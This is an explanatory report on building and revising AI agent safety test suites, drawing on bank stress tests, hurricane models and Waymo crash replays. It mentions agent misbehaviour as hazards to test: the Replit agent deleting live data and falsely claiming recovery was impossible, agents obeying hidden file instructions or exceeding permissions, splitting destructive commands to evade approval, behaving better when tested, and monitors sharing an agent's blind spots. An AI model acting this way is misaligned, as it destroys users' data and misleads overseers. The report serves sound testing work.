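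Historical scenarios were a weak test of the new securities because no earlier crisis could show how such products would behave. Some banks assessed the securities using the record of corporate bonds with the same credit rating, but the new products behaved very differently under stress. A developer makes a similar mistake if it relies on a model's safety record as a chatbot when giving that model control of a database.

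Hypothetical scenarios could have covered the new products, but banks generally chose moderate ones. Risk managers found it hard to win support for harsher ones because boards and senior managers often dismissed extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible. The banks already had some of the necessary knowledge. In some cases, household lending staff were cutting back on risky mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. A test that brought the two groups together might have revealed the disagreement.

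AI testers have one advantage over banks: they can run the actual system. A bank has to calculate its losses with a model, which may contain the same false assumptions as its everyday risk figures. However, an AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, a problem that doesn't arise when a bank stress-tests a loan portfolio.

### Reverse stress tests

The Basel Committee responded with 15 principles for banks and 6 for supervisors. It told banks to include forward-looking scenarios of varying severity, consider how other institutions would react, and collect views from across the organisation. It told supervisors to question a bank's methods when its test losses seemed unrealistically low. An AI regulator could likewise question a safety suite that every model passes. The Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced these principles with a more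 general set, after stress testing had become a core tool of supervision.

The 2009 principles also recommend reverse stress tests, in which a bank starts from an outcome such as its insolvency and asks what could cause it. In the committee's example, a bank with large holdings of complex credit products could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, and then checked whether its protection against those losses would still work. Some banks had bought that protection from specialist insurers whose own finances deteriorated just as the products lost value.

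AI developers should check whether their safeguards share a weakness. If a company uses one model as an agent and a closely related model as the monitor, an input that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. Testing the two separately would not show how often they fail together.

Before the crisis, most senior bankers saw little value in reverse stress tests because the outcomes seemed unlikely. The committee considers the tests especially useful for new products and for businesses where the usual models show an exceptionally good return for the risk. By analogy, an AI developer might start reverse stress testing with a new agent whose ordinary test results look unusually good.

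Banks have an easier starting point than AI developers. A bank's capital requirement is a known number, and analysts can calculate which combinations of losses would push its capital below that number. An AI developer can name an unacceptable outcome, such as a citywide blackout, but has no equivalent of a balance sheet from which to calculate how close its system is to causing it.

### Why experts still need past crises

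The banks' experts were constrained by what their managers found believable, so the banks' experience favours expert imagination over history less than it might seem to. A historical scenario helps because nobody can call it impossible. If a bank's invented "severe" recession is milder than one it has already been through, risk managers have a strong argument for a harsher test.

A past crisis also records shocks that occurred together. Experts in interest rates, property and lending may each propose a reasonable shock, but the shocks may not fit together, or may leave out how one makes another worse. The Basel Committee found that banks had underestimated the link between being unable to sell assets and being unable to borrow. A past episode containing both might have made that link clear. But old episodes contain only the links that existed then.

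The committee considers it problematic to estimate the probability of stress events in advance, because the statistical relationships behind such estimates tend to break down under stress. It therefore wants banks to give expert judgement proper weight. It also warns that the scenarios supervisors set for all banks, though useful for comparison, cannot replace tests designed for an individual bank. Public AI benchmarks have a similar limitation, because their designers do not know which tools and data a particular company will give its agent.

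### From past hurricanes to simulated ones

Hurricane insurers once relied even more heavily on experience. Before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, they judged the risk of natural disasters mostly by rules of thumb, according to Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997). Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, looked at past losses and each client's market share, a former catastrophe modeller recalls in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022).

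Averages of past losses are unreliable when rare events cause most of the damage. Suppose a storm has a 2% chance of striking each year and would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. But 30 years of records have a 55% chance of containing no such storm, in which case the average loss would be zero. Even one storm would raise the average to $333 million, so no 30-year record could give the right answer.

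A catastrophe model avoids this problem by simulating the storms. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* describes the usual sequence:

1. Generate tens of thousands of possible events, with their locations, strengths and frequencies.
2. Calculate how intense each event would be at each location.
3. Combine this with data on the insured buildings to estimate the damage.
4. Apply the terms of the insurance policies to find out what the insurer would pay.

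Milliman's *What is a catastrophe model?* adds that the building data can include construction material and roof type. The insurer runs thousands of simulated years and estimates the average annual loss and the chance of exceeding any given loss. For example, if 100 of 10,000 simulated years have losses above $10 billion, the modelled chance of such a year is 1%.

Applied Insurance Research, a modelling firm that later became AIR Worldwide, introduced its first hurricane model five years before Hurricane Andrew. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, the firm estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion (Churney and Ma, 2012). It faxed the figure to its clients, whose reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", Churney told Business Insurance (2012). The final insured losses were $15.5 billion, and Milliman reports that 11 insurers became insolvent.

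The estimate was 16% too low, but far better than the clients' belief that such losses were impossible. (Churney and Ma worked for AIR, which had an interest in telling the story.) The estimate is strong evidence only for the part of the model that calculates damage, because the storm had already arrived and the firm did not have to calculate the chance of such a storm. Karen Clark, the firm's modelling pioneer, argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) that Andrew was not a freak event and was far from the "Big One".

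Insurers widely adopted simulation after Hurricane Andrew but still used past storms. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) describes how modellers kept Andrew in their historical event sets and insurers used it as a benchmark for stress tests. An AI developer could likewise keep the Replit deletion as a fixed check while most of its agent scenarios go beyond it.

The simulated storms also depend on history, since hurricane models use records going back to 1900. Insurance Journal (2022) notes that modellers long assumed the past was a good guide to the future, but that climate change has made this assumption less reasonable. If the estimate of how often storms form is wrong, simulating 10,000 years makes its consequences more precise without correcting it.

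AI developers could benefit from separating events from exposure, as insurers do. When an insurer takes on 10,000 new houses, it can add them to the building data and rerun the same simulated storms. A developer could keep a library of ways an agent might fail, and recalculate the possible damage whenever the agent gets new customers or access to new systems.

Simulating the events themselves is much harder for AI misuse than for hurricanes. Physics dictates that hurricanes draw energy from warm water and weaken over land, so modellers can simulate storms nobody has seen and reject those that could not happen. No known scientific law limits which attacks people will try or how quickly the next AI model will improve. People misusing AI can also look for the weakest target, whereas a hurricane's path does not depend on how strong the buildings are.

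Even listing the possible harms is harder for AI. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with drug safety, where regulators already know what liver damage is and mainly need to find out how often a drug causes it. They point out that medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems for counting such harms. AI incident databases are an early attempt to develop the same for AI.

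### Estimating losses from hypothetical attacks

Terrorism insurance is a closer comparison, because terrorists also choose their targets. Under a federal programme, the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a 2024 request about a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The request specifies the street corner, the time, the wind and the area of contamination. Insurers must estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

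An insurer can answer the quoted request without knowing how likely the bombing is. It knows which buildings and employers it covers in the affected area, and physics limits how far the blast and contamination would spread. The insurer can therefore find out whether it could pay the claims, despite the uncertainty about terrorists' intentions.

AI testers could divide their questions the same way. Engineers at the power company could calculate how many homes would lose electricity if an intruder shut down a particular group of substations, and how long repairs would take. They would not need to know how often an AI system would help with such an attack. A regulator could also give several developers the same detailed misuse scenario and compare how well their safeguards handle it.

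However, one precise scenario can give false reassurance. An insurer with no customers in Atlanta would report no loss from a bomb there, even though the same bomb in Chicago might ruin it. A regulator's scenario for AI developers could mislead in the same way if it happened to involve a kind of request that their filters already blocked. The regulator should therefore vary the target and the method, and keep some versions private.

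### Replaying fatal crashes

Developers of self-driving cars can test their software using both physics and a large record of human driving failures. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested how the driving software of Waymo, a robotaxi company, would have handled fatal crashes. They identified all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Of these, 72 met their conditions, which included a speed limit of at most 45 miles per hour and a road that Waymo had mapped.

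An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the reconstructions or why. Waymo then replaced one human driver at a time with its software. Each replaced driver was either the initiator, whose unexpected action started the sequence, or the responder, who had to react. The 72 crashes provided 52 initiators and 39 responders.

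| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The responder result is a better test of skill than the perfect score as initiator, because many fatal crashes begin with speeding, drunkenness or a missed stop sign, and Waymo designs its software to follow traffic rules. But with 39 responder cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such crashes avoided is wide, from about 67% to 91%. Waymo also ran the study itself, on its own simulator.

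The simulation method deserves attention from AI testers. When Scanlon and colleagues put Waymo's software in the original car, they adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide unless the software took action. Without that adjustment, the software might have driven more slowly, reached the junction later and missed the other vehicle by luck. The researchers also started the simulation well before the other vehicle came into sensor range, so the software had a chance to avoid the emergency through ordinary careful driving.

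A tester recreating the Replit deletion faces both problems. An agent that works in a different order may pass without ever reaching the dangerous command, in which case the tester learns nothing about how it handles the danger. But if the tester starts the agent one step before the deletion, the test can't show whether the agent would have checked, an hour earlier, which database it was using.

Generated scenarios can cover situations that the crash records lack. Where Scanlon and colleagues did not know exactly when a traffic light had turned amber, they generated a few variations, trying the relevant timings at half-second intervals. If any led to a crash, they reported the one with the highest predicted injury. A tester could vary other features of a crash in the same way. Combining five speeds for the other car, ten moments for it to appear and three levels of visibility would turn one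 collision at a junction into 150 scenarios.

Like the variants of the Replit deletion, the 150 scenarios would show where the software begins to fail, but not how often it fails in use. The reconstructed crashes represent fatal crashes that human drivers had in one city, but Scanlon and colleagues warn that an automated car may have crashes that no human would, and that developers who rely on such a small set could overfit by tuning the software to those particular crashes. Waymo therefore also uses a broader collection of thousands of scenarios, drawn from ordinary driving, crash databases and its own road tests.

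### The 275-million-mile calculation

Waymo turned to simulation partly because road tests reveal little about rare crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles an automated car would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

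The calculation is the rule of three applied to driving. If *F* is the highest acceptable chance of a death in any one mile, the number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence is

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*)

With *F* = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109, this gives

*n* ≈ −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

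Even a car safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. A car as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has about a 22% chance. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the rate accurately, or to show that the car is 20% better than human drivers. The table gives their answers for deaths and for more common events, all at 95% confidence.

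| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for humans, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the time of the calculation, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, lists about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. The company reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. These figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Counting serious injuries together with deaths provides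 enough events for a useful comparison, but it would mislead if automated cars had a different ratio of deaths to injuries than human drivers.

Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, so slower roads may explain part of the difference in severity.

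AI testers can borrow the calculation more easily than the comparison with humans. AI tasks have no unit of exposure as natural as a mile, since one task can be a greeting and another a week of programming. For most AI tasks, nobody has measured how often a human would cause the same harm, so a tester who finds a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may not know whether that is better or worse than the human rate.

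### What a software change does to the evidence

The 275 million miles are evidence about the software that drove them. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, points out that all the evidence is certain to be relevant only if nothing changes. If developers change the software and know nothing about how the change affects safety, the count of miles restarts at zero.

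If the fleet of 100 cars gets new software every three months, it drives about 5.5 million miles with each version. Even with no deaths, those miles would show only that the death rate is below about 55 per 100 million miles, which is 50 times the human rate. Waymo's much larger fleet has the same problem. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles up to March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. Even with no deaths, those 50 million miles could rule out only rates above about 6 per 100 million, more than five times the human rate.

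Discarding all the earlier miles is usually too strict, because most updates leave much of the software unchanged. If engineers could show that an update at most doubles the death rate, the old bound of 1.09 would become 2.18, which is still informative. But they would need evidence for that limit beyond the old miles, such as results from rerunning the reconstructed crashes and generated scenarios on the new version.

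The mailing-list contributor also criticises the RAND calculation for ignoring everything known about a car except its mileage. The contributor and colleagues prefer to ask how much driving adds to the confidence that developers already had. In an invented example, design reviews and simulations justify 90% confidence that a new version is ten times as safe as human drivers, and leave a 10% chance that it is five times as dangerous. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that it is the dangerous version falls to under 1%. The driving is very useful here, but the conclusion depends on the initial 90%, which developers have to justify again for each update.

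Language models change at least as abruptly, and a new release can differ from the old one in almost everything it does. Developers can partly compensate by replaying a million old conversations with the new model before release, while a car needs months to cover new miles. Waymo can rerun its simulated crashes just as easily. But in both cases, the old system's behaviour helped determine which situations were recorded. If new driving software pulls out at junctions where the old version waited, the old logs will contain few examples of what happens next.

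## Setting the mix of scenarios and revising it

A new version of an AI system may meet situations that the old logs lack, so its developer has to keep revising the tests. A team can build and maintain a suite in six steps:

1. Write down the decision that the suite will inform.
2. Draw a table of hazards against sources of evidence.
3. Fill the empty cells, or record why they stay empty.
4. Divide the runs among the sources.
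5. Report the results from each source separately.
6. Set the dates and events that will force a revision.

### From the decision to a coverage table

Suppose a company must decide whether its coding agent may run commands on customers' live systems without a person approving each one. Before testing, the company writes down which results would make it keep the approvals, such as a failure rate above 0.2% in ordinary tasks or above 1% in a severe case. If no plausible result would make the company keep the approvals, it has no reason to run the suite.

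The team then lists the hazards that matter for the decision and notes what evidence it has for each.

| Hazard | Past incidents | Recorded use | Risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes live data | Replit deletion and variants | Replayed database tasks | Empty |
| Agent gives a false account of its work | Replit agent's claim that recovery was impossible | Replayed replies | Empty |
| Agent obeys instructions hidden in a file | Vulnerability disclosures | Empty | Attack paths through each tool |
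| Agent exceeds its permissions when a task is impossible | Attack on Hugging Face | Empty | Empty |
| Agent sends commands to power-control equipment | Empty | Empty | Fault tree |
| Hazard that nobody has named yet | Empty | Automated search for new failures | Empty |

The table shows gaps that a count of scenarios would not. A team could write 500 variants of the Replit deletion and still fill only one cell, much as InjecAgent's 1,054 cases covered only three of 12 attack surfaces. The table also shows readers what the suite leaves out. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they studied (34%) state which risks they do not cover.

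The last row is easy to neglect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because the policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more than it has committed to. One of the researchers also led the proposal that the criteria come from.

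### Filling the empty cells

A team should look for evidence before inventing a scenario. For impossible tasks, it could search its logs for runs in which the agent reported that it could not finish, then replay them with the new model. Many of the obstacles will be mundane, such as a missing password, but the replays will show how the agent reacts to obstacles that no tester designed.

For the risk-model cell on deleted data, the team would have to reason about what could happen instead. In a reverse stress test, it would start from a customer permanently losing all its data and work backwards to the causes. The customer would have to lose both the live data and every backup, so the team needs a scenario in which the agent's credentials allow it to delete both.

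To find hazards that nobody has named, the team can give the agent long, loosely specified tasks and ask people who did not write the tests to read the transcripts. Yu and colleagues also suggest letting outsiders submit failures they have found, and giving the benchmark a new version number when its maintainers add them.

Some cells will stay empty. If no power company uses the agent yet, the logs will have no record of how it behaves at one. The team should record why a cell is empty and when they will next check it, so that nobody mistakes an empty cell for a finding of no problems.

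### Dividing 10,000 runs

Suppose the team has 10,000 runs to divide among ordinary use, known failures and one modelled severe case. The runs for known failures give the agent tasks in circumstances like those of a past failure, such as a live database within reach. In the severe case, the agent repairs software at a power company, and its credentials also give it access to the equipment that controls the supply. The agent fails if it sends that equipment a command. All the figures are invented.

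| Source | Share of use | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.0316 | 0.03003 |
| Known failures | 0.049 | 2% | 0.1400 | 0.00686 |
| Modelled severe case | 0.001 | 30% | 0.4583 | 0.00046 |

The standard deviation measures how much the results of single runs vary. For a pass-or-fail test with failure rate *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is small when nearly every run passes.

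Weighted by share of use, the overall failure rate is 0.22%. The random error in the team's estimate of that rate depends on the number of runs *n* in each group:

variance = Σ share² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

One more run in a group lowers the variance by about share² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*². If an extra run would help more in one group than in another, the team can improve the estimate by moving a run to the first group. The division is best when an extra run would help equally in every group, which happens when *n* is proportional to share × standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman.

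Here Neyman allocation assigns 8,040 runs to ordinary use, 1,837 to known failures and 123 to the severe case. The standard error of the overall failure rate is then 0.037 percentage points. If the team instead divided the runs by share of use, into 9,500, 490 and 10, the standard error would be 0.046 points, and the team would need about 15,200 runs to bring it down to 0.037.

The team has to estimate the failure rates before it can calculate how to divide the runs among scenarios, so it makes sense to start with a few hundred trial runs. When some runs are more expensive than others, the best number of runs for each scenario is proportional to share × standard deviation ÷ √cost. If a run of the severe case cost 25 times as much as a run of the others, that case would get a fifth as many runs, relative to the others, as it would if all runs cost the same.

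Minimising the error in the overall failure rate treats a harmless bug and a blackout as equally important. To correct this, the team can weight each kind of failure by its harm and divide the runs in proportion to share × weight × standard deviation. Weights of 1 for ordinary failures, 10 for known failures and 1,000 for the severe case give 539 runs for ordinary use, 1,232 for known failures and 8,229 for the severe case, which is almost the reverse of the earlier split.

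The weights are therefore the most influential numbers in the calculation, and often the least well supported. Yu and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that distinguish degrees of severity, but only 14 justify the distinctions with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The weighted division also leaves too few runs for ordinary tasks, which make up 95% of the agent's work. With 539 runs and a failure rate of 0.1%, the team has a 58% chance of seeing no failures in those tasks.

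### Why one combined score misleads

With the same weights, the expected harm per task is

0.95 × 0.001 × 1 + 0.049 × 0.02 × 10 + 0.001 × 0.3 × 1,000 ≈ 0.31

The severe case contributes about 97% of the total, but its share of use is a guess. A tenfold error in either direction is quite possible for a situation that nobody has recorded. The total falls to about 0.04 if the true share is 0.0001 and rises to about 3.0 if it is 0.01.

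More runs on the severe case would not help much. With 123 runs, as in the unweighted division, random error in the test results leaves a margin of about ±0.08 on the total, at 95% confidence. Increasing the number to 8,229 would narrow the margin to about ±0.01, a tiny change compared with the range from 0.04 to 3.0.

The company would do better to measure the share. If a reviewer read 1,000 recorded tasks at random and found none in which the agent's credentials reached such equipment, a share of 0.01 would be very hard to believe, because it would produce such a sample only about 4 times in 100,000. If the share is 0.001, automatically classifying 100,000 tasks would find about 100 cases, enough to estimate the share to within about 20%, provided the classifier is accurate. This method works for accidents in current use, but not for attackers who hide their purpose or for customers the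 company does not have yet.

A combined score can also hide a decline in performance. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate in the severe case to 15%, but fails ten times as often in ordinary use. Expected harm falls from 0.31 to 0.17, so the score improves by 45% even though the model has become less reliable for most customers.

For these reasons, the team should give each source enough runs to answer its own question, and report the answers separately. A reasonable division would be 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000. The standard error of the overall failure rate would be 0.042 points, only slightly worse than the minimum of 0.037. If the results match the assumed rates, the report could look like this:

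| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded use | How often does the agent fail in current use? | 6 failures in 6,000 replayed tasks, so the rate is probably below 0.2% |
| Known failures | Do the old failures still occur? | 40 failures in 2,000 runs, all in 10 of the 100 scenarios |
| Modelled severe case | Can the failure happen, and under which conditions? | 600 failures in 2,000 runs, over 20 versions of the setting. Share of use unknown |

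Listing the 40 known failures by scenario is more informative than reporting an average failure rate of 2%. Ten scenarios fail in a fifth of their runs and need repairs, while the other 90 never failed. Because the runs come from only 100 scenarios, the average has a margin of error of about ±1.3 percentage points when applied to similar scenarios outside the suite. The margin would be ±0.6 points if all 2,000 runs were independent.

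In the severe case, running 20 versions 100 times each is more useful than running one version 2,000 times. The team would know each version's failure rate only to within about 9 percentage points, but it could see whether a warning or a separate set of credentials prevents the failure.

The company can now apply the limits it set at the start. The agent passes in ordinary use but fails badly in the severe case, so the company could drop the approvals for most customers and keep them wherever the agent's credentials give it access to control equipment. The company would not have found that solution from a total of 0.31. Touzet and colleagues found a similar division in all five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation. Each sets fixed requirements for unacceptable events and estimates the probability of other risks.

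### What the EU code of practice requires

In Europe, most leading developers have promised to do much of this. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the market. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

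That chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, considering incidents and near misses involving their own or similar models. For each risk, they must write "systemic risk scenarios" that describe how it might materialise. These are closer to the paths in a risk model than to evaluation scenarios. The Code sets no minimum number of scenarios; their number and level of detail need only be appropriate.

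The signatory must then build a risk model based on these scenarios, using methods that are at least "state of the art", and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of figures or a word such as "moderate". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not say which methods are state of the art, and that experts do not agree on this. Two developers could therefore use very different risk models and both comply with the Code.

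The Code lists incident databases among the possible sources of background information, along with forecasts and expert interviews. Signatories must use the information they gather when they design their evaluations, and must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must also draw out as much of the model's capability as a likely attacker could, and give it the kind of tools it will have in use. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations.

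After release, signatories must monitor how the model behaves. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and logs that protect privacy. Signatories must usually also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the one with the fewest safeguards. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its first formal requests for information, in late August, covered outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

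The Code thus requires developers to use both incident data and risk models, but lets each developer decide the balance. A signatory could comply with 100 scenarios based on incidents and five based on models, or the reverse, if it can defend the choice as appropriate.

### How reporting duties will change the record

The AI Act requires these developers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code adds deadlines that run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

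| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report must describe the harm, the model's involvement and the chain of events. A final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. It must analyse the causes, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. Testers need these details to reproduce a failure, and public records seldom have them.

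However, the reports go to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities, and the Code does not require anyone to publish them, so developers and regulators will probably learn much more than outside testers. Reports of near misses will also remain scarce, because a developer has to report a near miss only if it is part of a pattern connected to a serious incident.

The incidents of July 2026 were an early test of incident reporting. Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the attack on Hugging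 Face reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

Article 73 places a separate reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions. The European Commission wants to align its approach to these reports with international initiatives such as the OECD's common reporting framework, which would make records easier to compare. In 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, as the National Law Review explains. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so few Article 73 reports are likely before December 2027, even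 though Article 73 is in a different chapter.

California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the law's narrow definition, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without either. The Replit deletion would not have qualified under this definition. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary each year, and the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. Stelling and colleagues add that large developers must publish their safety frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate them.

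These duties will raise the number of reports even if AI systems become no more dangerous. Analysts should therefore keep compulsory reports separate from press-based records and start a new series when each duty takes effect. Compulsory reports will also arrive much sooner than press reports often do, so regulators could reduce the weight of cases faster as they age and still have enough recent ones.

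### Keeping the suite current

When a new incident or near miss is reported, the team should check whether the suite already had a scenario for it. If it did not, the team adds one. If the agent had passed a matching scenario and then failed in use, the scenario must have lacked something important, and another version of it may have the same fault. If the agent had failed the scenario and the company released the agent anyway, the problem lies in how managers used the results. The company's approval records are a good source of near misses, because every destructive command that a user refused counts as one.

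Leaked scenarios need replacing, since a model may have learned the answers. Test designers can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their files so that developers can find the test and exclude it from training data. The Code mentions respecting these strings as one way to keep results valid. The strings do not help if someone paraphrases the test in an article, so the team should also compare results on old scenarios and fresh ones of the same kind.

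A scenario that every model passes no longer helps to compare them, and Neyman allocation would give it no runs because its standard deviation is zero. If the scenario came from a past failure, the team should still keep it as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned, as software developers routinely do after fixing a bug. Twenty runs have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that has returned in 15% of runs, but only an 18% chance if it has returned in 1%. A single failure is a reason to investigate before blocking the release, because 2,000 regression runs with a remaining failure rate of 0.1% would produce about two failures by chance.

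Modelled scenarios need a different check. At each review, the team compares them with the incidents since the previous review, using features it wrote down in advance, such as the trigger and the action. It should also update the numbers in the risk model. For instance, if the first power company signs up, the team can inspect the credentials the company has granted instead of guessing at the agent's access to control equipment. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with new evaluations, incidents and red-team results.

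Test environments can be faulty as well. A commentary in SC Media says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. The testing firm Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. The commentary recommends a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, its network access, and the settings of the model and its safeguards. A team with such records can quickly find the runs a fault affected and repeat them.

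The team also needs to decide in advance what will force a revision:

| Event | What the team does |
|---|---|
| New model version | Reruns regression tests, replays recent use and repeats the severe cases |
| New tool, permission or type of customer | Redraws the coverage table and tests the affected rows before the change goes live |
| Serious incident or near miss, including one at another company | Checks whether the suite has a matching scenario, and adds or repairs one |
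| Leaked or saturated scenario | Writes a replacement and keeps the old one only as a regression test |
| Fault in the test environment | Finds the affected runs and repeats them |
| A use doubles or halves its share | Divides the runs again |
| Six months since the last review | Reviews every row, including the empty cells |

Several of these triggers match the Code. It requires developers to update the safety report they give the AI Office when they have good reason to think their case for release no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include new tools, changed uses, and serious incidents or near misses with the same or a similar model. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must normally send updates on their most capable models at least every six months.

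Attackers can improve a lot in six months, so a team that faces active attackers should repeat its misuse tests more often than its other tests.

A fixed list of triggers will miss some events. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader rule. Before release, a developer would write a structured argument that its system is safe enough. It would then report any event that weakens a claim in the argument, even if nobody was harmed. A team can use the same rule to decide when to revise its suite. Suppose the company's argument includes the claim that a user always sees a destructive command before the agent runs it. If a log shows that the agent once split such a command into harmless-looking parts, the claim is weaker and the team has to revise the suite. The rule works only if the claims are specific, because hardly any event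 would weaken a claim such as "the agent is generally careful".

### Comparing results over time

One objection to revising the tests is that this year's results can no longer be compared with last year's. A developer could make a model look safer by replacing hard scenarios with easy ones. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their safety policies without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes. Without such a log, outsiders would have the same difficulty judging changes to a test suite.

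The team can answer most of the objection by dividing the suite into a core that stays fixed between releases and a rotating part that contains new incidents, recent conversations and new modelled cases. When comparing two models on the core, the team needs about 1,140 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2%.

Whenever the rotating part changes, the team should also run the old model on the new scenarios. An invented example shows why:

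| | Core | Last year's rotating part | This year's rotating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| New model | 2% | Not run | 9% |

The rerun shows that the new scenarios are harder and that the new model does better on them than the old one. Without it, the team would see only that the failure rate on the rotating part had risen from 6% to 9%. The rerun requires access to the old model, which outside testers may lose when a developer withdraws it. The team should also keep the same grader or rescore the old transcripts with the new one. OpenAI could no longer fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 after it changed its deployment simulation.

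Like withheld variants, the rotating scenarios can also help show whether developers have tuned a model to the core scenarios. If a new model improves far more on the core than on the new scenarios, they probably have.

A core that never changes will eventually lose its value, because developers learn it and people stop using AI systems in the ways it represents. The team could replace a fifth of the core each year and run the outgoing and incoming scenarios once on the same model. After five years none of the original scenarios would remain, so comparing results over that period would depend on a chain of yearly comparisons, each with its own error. Regression tests for severe failures should stay in the suite after they leave the core, as long as the agent still has the access it would need to repeat those failures.
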